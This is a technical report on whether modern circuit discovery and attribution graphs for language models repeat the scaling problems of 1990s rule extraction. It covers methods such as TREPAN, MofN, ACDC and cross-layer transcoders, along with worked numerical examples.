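# Do circuit discovery and attribution graphs repeat the scaling failure of 1990s rule extraction?

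## What was rule extraction, and in what sense did it fail to scale?

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a set of if-then rules, or a decision tree, meant to behave like the network. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a literature review, dates the first method to 1988 and finds that many more followed in the 1990s. On many problems a neural network predicted better than a decision tree, but a doctor or a biologist could read only the tree. Extraction promised the network's accuracy in a form they could read. It worked on the small networks of the time, but the usual judgement since then is that it did not work on larger ones.

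In the 2020s researchers took up a similar project on language models, the networks behind chatbots. In circuit discovery, they look for the part of a model whose computation produces a particular behaviour. In an attribution graph, they trace which learned concepts and which words of the prompt contributed to one output. Like rule extraction, these methods replace a network with something readable, so they might fail in the same way. Whether they will depends on what went wrong with rule extraction, and the common summary ("it didn't scale") combines several different complaints.

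### Networks then and now

A neural network is a function made of many simple units. A unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. For unit i:

sumᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + θᵢ  and  aᵢ = f(sumᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the link from j to i, and θᵢ is the bias. In the 1990s f was usually the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 5 gives 0.99, and a sum of −5 gives 0.01. Input units hold the data, output units hold the answer, and hidden units stand between them. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples, without anyone specifying what a hidden unit should respond to.

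A trained neural network is hard to understand even though every number in it can be inspected. Craven's doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), gives three reasons. A typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one input on the output depends on the values of the others, so a reader cannot consider each input separately. And the concepts that matter in the problem are often spread across many hidden units, each of which helps represent several concepts.

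Today's language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position, the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the starting list plus everything earlier layers have added. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The MLP works on one position at a time. It is a small feed-forward network with one layer of hidden units, much like the networks from which people extracted rules in 1993, but with thousands of hidden units instead of dozens. After the last layer, the model converts the stream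 at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

### From weights to rules

Craven's introductory example has no hidden units. Five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, feed one output unit through weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. Each true input contributes its weight, and false inputs contribute nothing. The output is 1 if the total, including the bias, exceeds zero, and 0 otherwise. Three rules describe this network. A rule is valid only if the output is 1 for all values of the inputs it leaves out, which can be checked by giving those inputs their least favourable values.

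| The output is 1 if | Inputs in the rule, plus bias | Worst setting of the other inputs | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 and x3 are true | 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5 | x5 true, which takes off 4 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 | x3 false, which adds nothing | 1 |
| x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 | x2 false, which adds nothing | 1 |

All three totals stay above zero, so all three rules hold. (For the second rule, Craven prints 6 as the most that x3 and x4 can add. Their weights are 4 and 0, so the correct figure is 4, but the rule holds either way.) Dropping any condition would break the rule it belongs to. Without "x5 is false", the total for the second rule can drop to 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3. Without x1, the total is at most 4 + 4 − 9 = −1. Of the 32 possible inputs, 8 give an output of 1, and the three rules cover exactly those 8. Fidelity,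 the share of inputs on which a stand-in gives the same output as the network, is therefore 100%.

Any network with yes/no inputs and a fixed set of answers has an exact description of this kind, because it has a finite number of possible inputs. The open questions are whether anyone can find the description and how long it will be.

There are two main ways to extract rules from a network with hidden units. In unit-by-unit extraction (also called "decompositional"), the researcher writes rules for each hidden unit and each output unit separately and then combines them. Craven illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units and whose output is on if any of the three is on. One hidden unit is on if x1 and x2 are true, another if x2, x3 and x4 are true, and the last if x5 is true. Substituting these conditions into the output's rule gives a rule that uses only the inputs: the output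 is on if x1 and x2 are true, or if x2, x3 and x4 are true, or if x5 is true.

The procedure treats each hidden unit as either on or off, which is only roughly true with the logistic function. For example, an input sum of 1 gives an activation of 0.73, but the procedure treats it as 1. A link with a weight of 4 then passes on 2.9 instead of the 4 used in the rules. Craven observed that hidden units in trained networks often use such intermediate values, and when they do, rules that ignore these values will be inaccurate.

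Black-box extraction (called "pedagogical" in the same literature) avoids the assumption because it doesn't examine the units. The researcher feeds inputs to the network, records its outputs, and fits rules or a decision tree to them. A few intermediate methods, such as the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun's interval method, state their rules in terms of inputs and outputs but use the weights to check them. Whichever approach they took, researchers nearly always tried to explain the whole network. Of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues catalogued, 78 aim to describe the network's behaviour on all inputs and 3 explain single decisions.

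### A better language for rules

The rules above are conjunctions, so every condition in them must hold. Conjunctions are a wordy way to describe a unit, because a unit adds up evidence, and often only the number of pieces matters. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, give the example of a unit A with equal positive weights from B, C and D and a negative weight of the same size from E. A search for conjunctions returns four rules, all instances of the m-of-n rule "at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}". Craven's three rules likewise reduce to "x1 is true, and so are at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}".

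M-of-n expressions can make a rule set much shorter. In one artificial test problem that Towell and Shavlik used, the task is to decide whether exactly two of six conditions hold. This takes 15 rules of six conditions each when written as conjunctions, but only one rule with two clauses when written with m-of-n expressions. The size of an explanation therefore depends on the vocabulary of the rules as well as on the network, and a long rule set may show only that the extractor's vocabulary was poorly suited to what the network learned.

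Their procedure, MofN, works unit by unit:

1. Group the incoming links that have similar weights.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Drop the groups that never decide whether the unit is on.
4. Retrain the biases, with the weights held fixed, to repair the damage.
5. Write one rule for each unit and simplify it where possible.

In their example, a unit has seven incoming links, three with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, while two large weights add up to 12.2. The unit's threshold lies between those totals, so the small links never affect whether it activates, and the rule is "2 of 3" for the large links.

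They tested MofN on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, the borders between the DNA a cell keeps and the DNA it cuts out when making a protein. For comparison, they wrote SUBSET, an algorithm that searches for conjunctions as most published methods then did. SUBSET needed 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The MofN rule sets were about as long as the short lists of textbook rules the project had started with.

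On the training examples, MofN's rules also matched the network's answers more often than SUBSET's did, at 99% versus 87% for promoters and 93% versus 86% for splice junctions. For splice junctions, though, they agreed with the network on 95% of the examples it got right but only 31% of those it got wrong, so a reader could have learned little from them about why the network made mistakes.

MofN depends on an unusual kind of network, one built from existing rules. Towell and Shavlik started with rules that biologists had already written, translated them into a network, trained it, and extracted the revised rules. The hidden units had names before training, and the weights were already in neat groups. Even so, Towell and Shavlik called some of the resulting promoter rules "somewhat murky" and said they were not fully satisfied with how readable the rules were.

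### What Craven thought was wrong

In 1996 Craven surveyed a couple of dozen rule-extraction methods and judged that nearly all of them lacked generality, scalability or both. This report divides his criticisms under those two headings into five points.

1. The cost of the search grows exponentially. In a conjunction each input can appear as true, appear as false, or be absent, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules. For a single unit the sign of each weight shows which way that input pushes, and the number falls to 2ⁿ. In the five-input example that is a drop from 243 to 32. For the promoter network, which had 228 input units, 2ⁿ is still about 4 × 10⁶⁸. Researchers coped by limiting how many conditions a rule could have, at the price of missing the longer rules.

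2. Rule sets grow with the network, even when what the network has learned is no more complicated. This is a complaint about unit-by-unit extraction, and it is easy to see why it holds. Replace one hidden unit by two identical copies and halve their outgoing weights: the network computes exactly the same function as before, and the extractor now has an extra unit to write rules for.

3. Single hidden units often mean nothing by themselves. A network may use a large set of hidden units to represent a smaller set of concepts. A rule that correctly states when unit 17 is on then describes a fragment of several concepts and the whole of none.

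4. Fidelity costs size. Craven thought that on hard problems there might be no rule set that was both simple and highly faithful, and he complained that none of the existing methods let the user choose a point between the two. Towell and Shavlik ran into this when they wanted to print an example of SUBSET's output. They cut the promoter rules down to about three dozen, and the shortened set got about a quarter of the training examples wrong.

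5. Many methods only work on networks of a special design, or ones that have had special training. Craven's objection was that this dodges the problem. A network that somebody has trained to be easy to read will in general learn something different from the ordinary network that performed best, and the ordinary network is the one that needed explaining.

He also noticed that the most general methods tended to scale worst. Thrun's method accepts almost any network but tends to return rules that are too narrow. A method by Jay Alexander and Michael Mozer, which finds m-of-n rules by matching weights against templates, is fast, but it assumes that the inputs are discrete and that each hidden unit represents something.

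The evidence behind the five points is uneven. The count of possible rules is a mathematical result. Craven could cite several experiments for the claim that conjunctive rule sets become too large to read, including the one with SUBSET. In another, Towell and Shavlik report, an early system by Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano produced more than 400 rules for just one of the network's 23 outputs, even though it limited rules to four conditions. Craven offered the point about growth with network size as a general observation and did not plot rule counts against network size to support it.

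### TREPAN

Craven's own answer was to stop looking inside the network. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, an earlier paper he wrote with his supervisor, Jude Shavlik, had already introduced the main idea, which was to treat extraction as a learning problem instead of a search. The network can label any example, and an ordinary learning algorithm can learn from those labels. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, builds a decision tree this way.

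A decision tree classifies a case through a series of tests, each of which determines the next branch, until the case reaches a leaf with an answer. Standard programs such as C4.5 learn the tests from the training data, but each test divides the remaining examples into smaller groups, leaving less data for choosing later tests. When TREPAN has too few examples at some point in the tree, it generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path so far, uses the network to classify them, and chooses the next test from the enlarged sample. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples for every choice. It draws the new inputs from the range of values seen in the training data so that the tree is most faithful to the network where real cases are likely to fall.

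Two further design decisions keep the tree small. Its tests are m-of-n expressions: the program starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either leaving m as it is or raising it by one. And it grows the tree where growth will help most. For each unfinished node n it computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is how often the tree already gives the network's answer there. A node that receives 30% of cases and matches the network on 80% of them scores 0.06. One that receives 5% and matches on half scores 0.025 and has to wait. Growth stops when the remaining nodes each contain, with high probability, only one class, or when the tree reaches a limit that the user sets. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 internal nodes, the size of a full tree four tests deep.

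They tested it on four problems: diagnosing heart disease (303 examples, 13 inputs), recognising promoters (468 examples, 57 inputs), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples, 64 inputs), and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes (435 examples, 15 inputs). They measured accuracy and fidelity on examples held out of training, and averaged the node counts over several runs.

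| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

On all four problems, the tree copied from the network beat the tree learned from the data, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On protein coding, the copied tree had 10 nodes and C4.5's had 155. Craven and Shavlik concluded that TREPAN "scales well to large networks and problems with high-dimensional input spaces".

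The results support that claim less well than they first seem to. The networks had a single hidden layer with at most 40 units, a respectable size at the time, but the results don't show what happens as networks grow. C4.5 learned the 155-node tree from the data, without seeing the network and without a limit of 15 nodes, so that tree isn't a failed extraction. An m-of-n test is also more complex than one of C4.5's tests. Counted in symbols, TREPAN's protein-coding tree is still much smaller than C4.5's (36 against 155), but its trees for the other three problems are larger, slightly so for voting (20.8 against 20.1) and heart disease (20.8 against 17.5) and about twice as large for promoters (23.8 against 11.2). Those counts were also the only measure of readability, and nobody asked readers to use the trees.

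The limit on nodes matters most for the question of scale. A tree capped at 15 nodes stays small however large the network is, so any difficulty has to show up as lost fidelity. There are signs of this on the two DNA problems, which had the most inputs. On both, the tree differed from the network more often than the network was wrong, at 7.6% versus 5.9% of cases for protein coding and 14.3% versus 9.4% for promoters.

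Craven acknowledges this trade-off in his thesis. He says that trees that model their network completely are often too complex to understand and sometimes impossible to build, so TREPAN tries to gain as much fidelity as possible from each added node. Measured against the five complaints, TREPAN needs neither an exponential search nor special training. It doesn't depend on hidden units being meaningful because it doesn't examine them. It limits the size of the explanation by giving up some fidelity. It also doesn't show how the network reaches its answers, since it can't distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in very different ways.

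### Three things that "failure" can mean

The criticism that rule extraction became too slow to run is true of exhaustive searches for conjunctions, but not of every method. Exhaustive searches took exponential time even when cleverly ordered. By contrast, Towell and Shavlik estimated that MofN's running time is roughly proportional to the cube of the number of links into a unit, and TREPAN needs only the network's answers to queries.

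Another criticism is that the methods ran but produced rules nobody could understand. The evidence from the period is strongest on this point. One small DNA network yielded several hundred rules, and in another case a single output unit yielded over 400. These figures count rules and conditions and don't measure whether people understood them, but it is hard to imagine a biologist learning much from 1,582 conditions.

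The remaining criticism is that hardly anyone used the results. Craven and Shavlik (1999) made it themselves in *Rule Extraction*, writing that after nearly a decade of active research, the technology had not had as much impact as it should have. They argued that it could still matter a good deal, in data mining and other fields, if researchers attended to several issues they commonly overlooked. A method can run quickly and produce short, faithful trees and still go unused, so low impact is weak evidence of a failure to scale.

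Present-day interpretability researchers are likely to meet the claim that rule extraction failed to scale in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues that puts rule extraction and circuit discovery into one history. They write that as networks grew, extracted rules and trees stopped giving readable explanations "beyond a certain size". They also write that scaling made the old methods either intractable or hard to interpret after 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet set off the growth of deep learning, which combines the first two charges. Neither passage cites a study or measurement for this, or gives the size at which the methods broke down. The claim fits what Craven said about much smaller networks, and it is probably right about the methods he criticised. But it is an informed summary by people who work on something else, and it is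 not based on tests of TREPAN or its relatives on AlexNet.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that papers on rule extraction fell off after the 1990s, well before AlexNet and the deep networks that supposedly defeated the field. They suggest that the cause may have been a general loss of interest in neural networks. When neural networks came back, some researchers tried again. DeepRED and REM-D fit decision trees to the units of a deep network and merge the resulting rules through the layers until they link inputs to outputs. Their running time grows exponentially with the depth of the network and the size of the training set, and a later method, ECLAIRE, was designed to avoid this. El Mekkaoui and colleagues still judge most of the 81 methods to be suitable mainly for shallow networks.

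## How do circuit discovery and attribution graphs work?

Rule extraction was usually meant to explain the whole network, while circuit discovery starts with one behaviour, such as completing a date sensibly. Early circuit discovery methods used the model's built-in components as their units. Later, attribution graphs used learned features instead, because a single component usually has many unrelated functions.

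### Finding circuits by patching

The basic experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a prompt that shows the behaviour, replaces one component's activation with the value it had on a different prompt, and measures how much the output changes. If the output hardly changes, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on that component.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the Greater-Than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had worked out by hand in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model completes the year with a number above 17. The score for the behaviour is the probability of endings above 17 minus the probability of the rest. The replacement activations come from similar sentences whose first year ends in 01, so that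 almost any ending would be acceptable. Replacing a component's activation with one from an 01 sentence will change the answer if the component carries the "17" forward, but not if it only handles grammar. Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced the comparison itself to MLPs in the late layers. Earlier components, including several attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer), picked out the year.

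Some researchers replace a component's activation with zero, and others use its average. Conmy and colleagues prefer its activation on another real prompt, because more interpretability projects had used that approach. They credit Chan and colleagues (2022) with the argument that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could really have.

By 2023 several groups had found circuits this way, with a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues described what these projects had in common. Researchers chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score, decided how finely to divide the model, and then patched repeatedly to strip out connections that didn't matter. Their algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching:

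1. Draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace what the edge carries with its value on the altered prompt.
4. If this moves the model's output by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

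ACDC uses the KL divergence to measure how far the output moves. The divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the edges deleted so far have raised the divergence to 0.050. ACDC deletes an edge if removing it raises the divergence to 0.053, because the increase of 0.003 is smaller than τ, but keeps an edge if removing it raises the divergence to 0.090.

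On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit. This is good evidence that ACDC can do what the researchers did, but weaker evidence that either method found the model's real algorithm, since the hand-made circuit came from the same kind of patching.

Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose circuits were known because another program had compiled them from written algorithms. ACDC did poorly on both when they replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, their preferred method, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when they used zeros instead. In a different experiment, the result depended on the order in which ACDC tried the edges. Conmy and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is not robust.

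### Why whole components were too coarse

ACDC shows which components matter for a task and how they connect, but not what each one does. If it finds that a certain MLP matters for Greater-Than, somebody still has to work out what that MLP does with its input. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units and processes every token the model reads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the paper from the AI company Anthropic that introduced the current form of attribution graphs, argues that components of this size play many unrelated roles. The same MLP could appear in a circuit for dates and in a circuit for pronouns but do unrelated things in each.

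Dividing the model into single neurons gives smaller parts that are just as hard to label, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that earlier circuits were unsuitable for many practical uses because they consisted of polysemantic heads and neurons. Craven had made much the same criticism of rules for single hidden units.

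The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if their activations can be negative. The model gives each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the neurons' activations are 1 and 0. To check for a concept, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's direction and adds the results. It gets 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for each of the others. A unit that ignores negative sums can therefore detect any of the three, as long as they rarely occur together. But the first neuron helps represent all three concepts, and its activation is −0.5 for both the second and the third, so a researcher who looks at that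 neuron alone can't tell those two apart.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. It is an extra network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list:

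z = ReLU(E x + b)  and  x̂ = D z + c

Here x is the list of activations, z holds one number for each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to minimise the squared difference between x̂ and x plus, typically, a penalty proportional to the sum of z, so the best solution rebuilds x accurately from only a few active features. In the example with two neurons, an ideal sparse autoencoder would learn three features, one for each direction. The list of features is often at least 32 times as long as x, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for making attribution graphs.

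Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output words it makes more likely, then give it a label such as "Polish surnames".

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for circuits, though. They describe what the model represents at one point, and a circuit also has to explain how the model gets from one point to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give an example. Suppose that patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames, located before an MLP, helped to activate another feature after it. Would an English surname have had the same effect? Does the Polish feature always have it? The experiment can't answer these questions. Each feature is spread over a great many neurons, and how each neuron responds depends on everything else that reaches it on that prompt. In symbols,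 the effect of an earlier feature z on a later feature z′ is approximately

z × (∂z′/∂y) × (∂y/∂z)

where y is the activation of the MLP between them. The last factor is the rate at which the MLP's activation changes with z, and it differs from input to input.

A transcoder gets around this by replacing the MLP. It has the same equations as a sparse autoencoder but a different target: it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Writing TC(x) for the prediction, the quantity it minimises is

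‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

and a larger λ gives fewer active features at the price of a worse prediction. With the transcoder in the MLP's place, the path from one feature to the next no longer runs through the MLP's neurons. At a single token position, the contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the list of numbers that feature i adds to the residual stream when its activation is 1, and eⱼ is the list of weights with which feature j reads the stream. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The activation zᵢ varies with the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 2 contributes 1.0 on one prompt and an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 on another.

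Researchers can therefore learn something about a feature without running the model. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed how strongly every token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The top results included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Polish and similar surnames. Researchers doing unit-by-unit extraction likewise read a unit's conditions off its weights. Contributions that pass through attention are harder to determine, because they also depend on the attention weights between tokens, which change with the prompt.

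### The cross-layer transcoder

With one transcoder for each layer, circuits tend to contain long repetitive chains, because models often strengthen the same information over several layers and each layer's transcoder represents it as another feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. They use a cross-layer transcoder to collapse such chains. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

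Let xₗ be the residual stream at layer l, and yₗ the true output of that layer's MLP. The encoder computes the feature activations at each layer:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder predicts the MLP output at layer l from the features of that layer and every layer before it:

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

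where Dₖₗ is the matrix through which the features of layer k write to layer l. Training minimises the sum of two losses, one for reconstruction and one for sparsity:

reconstruction loss = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σᵢ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

The sparsity loss adds up one term for every feature i in every layer. ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector containing all of feature i's decoder weights, so lowering the feature's activation and raising its decoder weights to compensate doesn't reduce the penalty. The researcher chooses the constants λ and c. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Doubling its input from 2 to 4 raises it only from 0.96 to just under 1, so making a strongly active feature more active barely increases the penalty. The total therefore behaves roughly like a count of the active features.

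Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. Collapsing the chains makes circuits easier to read but can hide things the model does. In the Copenhagen example, single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder doesn't show this, and Ameisen and colleagues say it is unfaithful to the original model if the model does work that way.

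### Building an attribution graph

The replacement model is the original model with each MLP's output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction of it. It can run by itself, but even the best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which is fitted to a single prompt and matches the original exactly on that prompt.

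1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, including how much attention each token pays to each earlier one. The transcoder's encoder then shows which features are active at each position.

2. Freeze the attention weights at their recorded values, and do the same for normalisation. (Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size.) Both quantities normally depend on the activations in complicated ways. When they are held constant, attention and normalisation only multiply and add.

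3. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction and add an error term for each layer and position, equal to the MLP's true output minus the reconstruction. Every activation and the final output now match the original's.

4. Create a node for each prompt token, each active feature, each error term and each likely next token. In *circuit-tracer*, the next tokens are the ten most probable ones, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. Then compute the edges, each of which is the source's activation multiplied by the linear weight from source to target. The weight adds up all the direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

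5. Prune the graph down to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

The exact match in step 3 is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because even a transcoder that always predicted zero would match. The error terms would then supply the entire MLP output, and almost everything in the graph would come from error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones and which nobody can interpret.

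Here is a toy case with made-up numbers for one feature, T, and everything that feeds it:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge into T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature B | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Feature C | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.7 |

The total of 1.7 is T's pre-activation, the input to JumpReLU. If T's threshold is 1.0, T is active at 1.7, and the edges account for all of it. A and B raise the total, C lowers it a little, and 0.3 comes from something the transcoder failed to capture. The edges don't directly show what would happen without one of the sources. Without A, the total would be 0.7, which is below the threshold, so T's activation would drop to 0 even though A supplied only 1.0 of the 1.7.

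Pruning needs a measure of influence that includes indirect paths. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and divides each edge by the total going into its target. Feature A's share of T is then 1.0/2.1, or 48%. If T in turn has a 50% share of the output, A's influence through T is 0.48 × 0.5, or 24%. With all the shares in a matrix M, the sum over paths of every length is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

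where I is the identity matrix. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. Without some pruning, even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. They call their thresholds arbitrary, and other people set them differently. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, first limits it to the 4,096 most influential features and then keeps 80% of the influence for nodes and 95% for edges.

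Because step 2 freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph omits the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Freezing normalisation is usually less of a problem, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, warn that an intervention could change the true normalisation factors a good deal, making the frozen ones wrong.

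### The "DAG" example

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method by giving the 18-layer model a prompt that names an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model finished the acronym with the single token "DAG".

They grouped the features in the pruned graph into supernodes. For example, three features active on "Digital" responded to different spellings and contexts of the word. Only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, and all three features had positive edges to the same later features, so they became one supernode.

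Three main paths lead from the prompt to the output. The "Digital" features feed the "say D_" features, which promote D as the first letter. The "Analytics" features feed "say _A", which promotes A as the second letter, and the "Group" features do the same for a final G. Closer to the output, "say DA_" combines the first two letters, and "say DAG" promotes the complete answer. Other features respond to being inside an acronym, or to the N already in the prompt, and these also raise the probability of "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

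The graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model might work differently. To check, the researchers suppressed one supernode at a time in the original model by flipping the sign of each feature's normal value (from 2 to −2, for example). They then measured the effect on the other supernodes and the output. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, and the "say DA_" supernode weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". Both results agree with the graph.

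Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the output. Multiplying the activation of "say _A" by −5 instead of −1 had a clear effect. The researchers attribute the weaker effect of suppressing "say _A" partly to the size of its supernode, which contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six.

Some of these results were almost guaranteed. The intervention changes what a feature writes to the residual stream, and with attention frozen, that change reaches the feature's direct targets through the same weights used to compute the graph's edges. Ameisen and colleagues make this point and say the real test is whether the effects further along the path also appear. The effect of "Digital" on "say DA_" is such a test if it passes through "say D_".

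The test is also lenient. For each supernode, they tried several ranges of layers and used the one that reduced the output most. They also reversed features, which is a bigger change than switching them off. So the experiment is much better evidence for the order of the steps in the graph than for the sizes of the edges. They describe the validation in their case studies as "very coarse".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested a path more strictly. They used Qwen-3, a family of openly available models, and prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". In the graphs, features for "accountant" fed features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set features like those for "accountant" to zero on examples the models got right, performance on the "an" examples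 fell. When they multiplied these features by five on examples the models got wrong, performance improved greatly. Multiplying randomly chosen features instead didn't help.

They then repeated both interventions with all the other features held fixed, so that "accountant" could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, which is consistent with the graph, where much of the influence of "accountant" on the output passes through the features in between.

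### Old devices and new ones

Barez and colleagues note that circuit discovery resembles research from the 1990s that turned recurrent networks into finite automata. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time, and finite automata are machines that move between a fixed set of states. That research is closely related to rule extraction, but the pairings in the table below are this report's own. In the third row, the "rule-friendly cost function" is an extra term that some researchers in the 1990s added when training a network, to favour weights or activations that rules could describe. In the fourth row, "distilled" means trained to imitate another model.

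| 1990s device | Present-day device | What they have in common | Where the pairing breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-by-unit rules | Circuits | Both explain each part by what feeds it and then link the parts from input to output. | The rules cover every unit and all inputs. An ACDC circuit covers one task, and an attribution graph covers one prompt. A rule gives the conditions under which a unit is on, while an edge gives only the importance or size of a contribution. |
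| Clusters of similar weights in MofN | Supernodes | Both let a reader treat several similar things as one. | MofN clusters links by weight, automatically, and changes the network by averaging them. People group features by their role on one prompt, and the model stays as it was. |
| Rule-friendly cost functions | Sparsity penalties | Both add a term to training that trades some accuracy for readability. | The old term changed the network that needed explaining. A transcoder's penalty changes only the transcoder, so the loss of accuracy shows up as error terms. |
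| Black-box trees, such as TREPAN's | Distilled stand-ins, such as the replacement model | Both train a second model to imitate the first. | TREPAN used only the network's final answers, and people could read its tree directly. A transcoder learns from the inside of the model and can have millions of features, so people read graphs derived from it instead. |

The difference between clusters and supernodes may shrink. Ameisen and colleagues tried to form supernodes by clustering, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work of grouping.

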